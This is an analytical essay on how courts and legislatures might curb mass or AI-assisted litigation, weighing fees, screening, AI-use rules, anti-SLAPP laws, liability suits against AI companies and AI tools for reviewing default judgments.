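Agencies have had trouble writing similar rules. In March 2018 the Education Department's civil rights office adopted a rule for dismissing complaints that continued a pattern of filings by one person or group and unreasonably burdened its staff. The rule affected Marcie Lipsitt, a Michigan advocate who had filed more than 2,000 complaints about school websites that people with disabilities couldn't use. Many of her complaints had led schools to agree to fix their sites. Advocacy groups sued, and the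 office dropped the rule that November.

### Fees, page limits and early screening

A higher filing fee would be the easiest limit to administer, but it would deter people with small, legitimate claims before it deterred mass filers. If the man with the credit report expects his claim to bring in $600 and values his drafting time at $60, any fee above $540 would keep him out of court. At $540 a lawsuit, the 200-person campaign would pay $108,000, only $27,000 more than it pays now. The fee would also do little to deter the persistent litigant, who pays it once and can then file 50 papers. A waiver would help the man only if he were poor enough to qualify, and equally poor members of the campaign could get one too.

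Congress set tougher limits on prisoners in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. Prisoners who can't afford the filing fee must pay it in installments, and they have to complain to prison officials before they sue over prison conditions. A prisoner who has had three cases dismissed as frivolous, malicious or without a valid claim must usually pay the whole fee in advance. The law professor Margo Schlanger found that prisoners' federal civil suits fell by 43% from 1995 to 2001, while the number of incarcerated people rose by 23%. The remaining cases didn't succeed more often, as they should have if the law had mostly removed weak ones. Schlanger concluded that good cases had also become harder to bring and to win.

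Length limits do less harm. Federal appeals courts generally limit a main brief to 13,000 words, which software can count for free. A judge can also order a litigant to file no further motions without permission, which would have dealt with most of the Florida couple's papers. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Susan Griffin, a judge on British Columbia's highest court, gave litigants that warning in October 2026. The man with the credit report could easily work within these limits, since judges would rather have two or three clear pages from him anyway. The campaign could too, because its 200 complaints can all be short.

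Early screening is better for targets, because they pay nothing if a judge dismisses the case before the plaintiff serves the complaint. Federal courts already have to screen cases with fee waivers, and they could do the same for every complaint filed without a lawyer. If each took an hour, screening the 41,490 self-represented cases of fiscal 2025 would require about 21 full-time workers across 94 districts. The added work would be less than that, because more than a third of self-represented plaintiffs have fee waivers, and courts should already be screening their cases.

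Screening can catch a missed deadline or a court without jurisdiction, but it rarely catches invented facts, because at this stage the judge has to assume that nearly anything plausible in the complaint is true. Most of the complaints in a campaign with 200 believable stories would therefore get through. A hurried reader might still reject the complaint from the man with the credit report if it was badly organized and the reader overlooked his valid claim.

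### Rules on the use of AI

Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker* indexes US court rules on generative AI. Some rules ban its use, some expressly permit it, and many others require people to disclose AI use or verify the results.

A ban burdens only the people who obey it. The man with the credit report would have to draft his complaint by hand again, and suing would no longer be worthwhile. A harasser who ignored the ban could file as easily as he does now, and detectors aren't reliable enough to prove that he used a chatbot. Guo notes that some rules treat the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw differently from other AI, which may put litigants who can't afford them at a disadvantage.

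Disclosure is less harmful and could save staff some time, because they could first check the citations in papers that disclose AI use. But people who admit to using AI would then get more scrutiny than people who lie about it.

California's disclosure law for lawyers, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, also covers citations. According to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), the lawyer responsible for a court paper must personally verify every citation in it, whether or not AI supplied it. ComplexDiscovery reports that the law firm Farella Braun + Martel has warned that this could make legal services more expensive, because the lawyer can't leave the checking to junior staff. The requirement would not affect litigants who represent themselves, such as Sauve.

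### Anti-SLAPP laws and sham lawsuits

Most US states have laws against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation, which are suits meant to punish someone for speaking out. In California, a defendant can file a special motion within 60 days of receiving the complaint. The judge decides whether the suit arises from something the defendant said on a public issue or in a petition to a court or agency. If it does, the plaintiff has to show, usually without discovery, that he has enough evidence to win. If he can't, the judge strikes the claim and orders him to pay the defendant's legal fees.

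A law like this would have helped Elvira Lobato, the journalist whose article led members of Brazil's Universal Church to file 105 suits, because defendants can find a lawyer more easily when they might recover fees. But her side would still have needed to file a motion in every case, whereas Brazil's newer rule lets a target have all the suits moved to one court. An anti-SLAPP law would not help a small company facing 200 suits over defective goods, because those claims don't concern speech. The United States also has no federal anti-SLAPP statute, and several federal appeals courts don't apply the state ones.

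Anti-SLAPP laws can also protect a harasser. If a nurse sued someone for falsely accusing her to a licensing board, he could file an anti-SLAPP motion, because a report to the board counts as a petition. She would then have to produce her evidence early, and she would owe his legal fees if she lost the motion. In *Jarrow Formulas v. LaMarche* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that the state's anti-SLAPP law applies even to suits for malicious prosecution, the traditional remedy for someone who has defeated a baseless lawsuit.

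The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, which includes suing and complaining to agencies, so a target generally can't collect damages from someone just for filing unless the filing was a sham. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could have expected to win it and the plaintiff meant to hurt a competitor through the process itself rather than the result.

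Some courts use a different test for a series of lawsuits. In *USS-POSCO v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council* (1994), a federal appeals court asked whether labor unions had a policy of suing regardless of merit. The unions had won 15 of 29 suits, so the court found that the suits were not a sham.

This test would cover an organizer who generated 200 complaints without looking into the facts, but not the man with the credit report. To use it, the target would have to identify the organizer, prove the policy and pay for a second lawsuit. The exception mostly comes up in disputes between companies or unions that can afford that second suit.

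### Holding AI companies liable

Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI would shift the cost of bad filings to the chatbot's maker. The insurer wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services, according to *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (The Japan News, 2026). The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) summarized the arguments. Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with a settlement Graciela Dela Torre had signed, helped her abuse the legal process, and practiced law without a license. Kalish reports that she made more than 60 filings, while earlier accounts gave at least 44.

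OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool," and that a tool can't have the knowledge or intent that the settlement and abuse-of-process claims require (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026). Nippon's complaint alleges that ChatGPT "was aware of the settlement agreement" (ABA Journal, *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*). Nippon also replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool and allegedly knew about Dela Torre's chats from monitoring conversations.

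Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent because it calls ChatGPT a helpful tool for people without lawyers but also a mere predictor of words. These descriptions seem compatible, since a book of sample complaints is useful even though it contains nothing about the reader's case. But a reader can't ask a book about one woman's settlement, and answering such questions is a large part of what lawyers do.

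Both sides may also learn less about AI from the result than they hope, because of the statute Nippon chose. An Illinois law has barred corporations from providing legal services since 1917, but Kalish notes that Nippon relies instead on an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

Senate Bill S7263, introduced in the New York State Senate (2025), would make chatbot operators liable for damage their chatbots cause by impersonating certain licensed professionals. Telling users they are talking to an AI would not protect the operator, Mondaq explains. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and was still there in the latest record on LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

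Critics object that the bill covers much more than impersonation. Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot with an invented bar number is dangerous, but argues that the bill leaves courts to guess where legal information ends and legal practice begins. In Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the bill to removing law books from libraries.

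In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer," to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a real lawyer. The order penalizes false advertising but does not stop people from using chatbots.

If fear of liability led the big chatbot companies to refuse legal work, a person who wanted help disputing a credit report would probably give up, while a determined harasser could download a free model and run it on his own computer. But a chatbot company could notice one account writing 200 different complaints against the same business, a pattern no single court would see. Requiring the company to refuse that work would affect very few honest people, although it would have to monitor its users' legal conversations to comply.

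### AI tools for courts

Courts are also trying out AI. The company Learned Hand sells a tool that summarizes motions, writes research memos and drafts rulings. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is paying a little over $300,000 for a pilot that runs into early 2027, and half a dozen civil judges have access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement, and attorneys there mainly use the tool for memos, CalMatters reports.

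It isn't clear how far the Los Angeles pilot affects real cases. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling. But a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court is testing the tool on motions judges have already decided, and that regular use is months or years away. The contract allows tests on live cases.

Learned Hand says its software checks every sentence of a draft and gives the judge links to the sources. The company also says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilot, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the drafts were wrong.

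Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, raised an objection besides accuracy, telling the Los Angeles Times that a judge who sees a proposed ruling before forming a view will be influenced by it. A judge outside the pilot made the same argument, calling the draft a psychological "reference point." Hochman acknowledged that human clerks' drafts have this effect too. But software can produce a draft for every motion, and a busy judge has a strong reason to accept it because disagreeing takes longer.

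The losing side may never know that AI was used, because both courts require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. Someone who suspects that AI decided their case will also find it hard to sue. In August 2026 a federal judge in Nevada dismissed such a suit against a state judge because judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, ComplexDiscovery reports. The usual remedy is an appeal, which is hard for a poor person to pursue.

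The evidence is better for a narrower task, reviewing requests for default judgments. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, Los Angeles court staff review the collector's request to win by default. They receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year and spend an average of four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which a company that had bought the debt won by default. In 4% of them, defects such as a missed deadline for suing should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

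They then built a tool, the Default Assistant, to help with these reviews. It converts the case file to text, finds the pages relevant to each legal requirement and copies the relevant passages. It discards any quotation it can't find in the original file. A language model then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, and the reviewer sees the passages next to the recommendation.

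To test it, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, who reviewed 12 cases each, some with the tool and some without. Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on an average requirement and 25.9% faster. The benefit was greatest where they had to search many pages for one fact:

| What the students checked | Correct without the tool | Correct with it | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
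|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Date of last payment and deadline for suing | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

The results are encouraging but are weaker evidence about the worst cases, because the reviews included only 11 instances of a defect that should have prevented any judgment. Students without the tool caught eight, and students with it caught nine. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on points that other students got right unaided. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Court staff are more experienced but have less than half that time, and they may rely on the tool more.

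Even a tool this good wouldn't make up for a lack of staff. The audit team needed 14.1 minutes to review a case carefully. At that pace, 30,000 requests would take about 7,050 hours, compared with the 2,000 hours staff now spend. If the tool cut that time by 25.9%, the requests would still take about 5,200 hours.

Unlike most of the other measures, the Default Assistant protects poor people from companies that file in bulk. If a debt buyer sued the man with the credit report over the stranger's debt and he never responded, the tool might catch a missing document. It works because California law lists what to check. It would be much less useful against an individual harasser, because no checklist can establish whether a complaint describes a real conversation.

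### A campaign that uses many names

The 200-person campaign is hard to stop because each member looks like the man with the credit report. A judge can group similar suits in her court and handle them together, and a panel of federal judges can send related suits from different districts to one judge for everything before trial. Both measures depend on what the suits have in common, so nobody has to prove that someone organized them. They save the target much repeated work. But if the man's suit is among 199 false ones, he has to wait while the judge sorts them out.

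A court could instead put every new suit against the company on hold after the first 20. That would stop the campaign, but it would also help any company that had really wronged 200 people.

Requiring every plaintiff to come to court soon after filing would expose invented plaintiffs and deter reluctant ones, as hearings did in Georgia's voter challenges. It would also cost the man with the credit report a day's pay. Eight hours at $20 an hour would add $160 to the cost of his lawsuit, raising it from $465 to $625. His claim is worth $600 to him, so he would not sue. A half-hour video hearing would cost him only $10 in pay, and the organizer would still need 200 real people to appear on screen and explain their claims.
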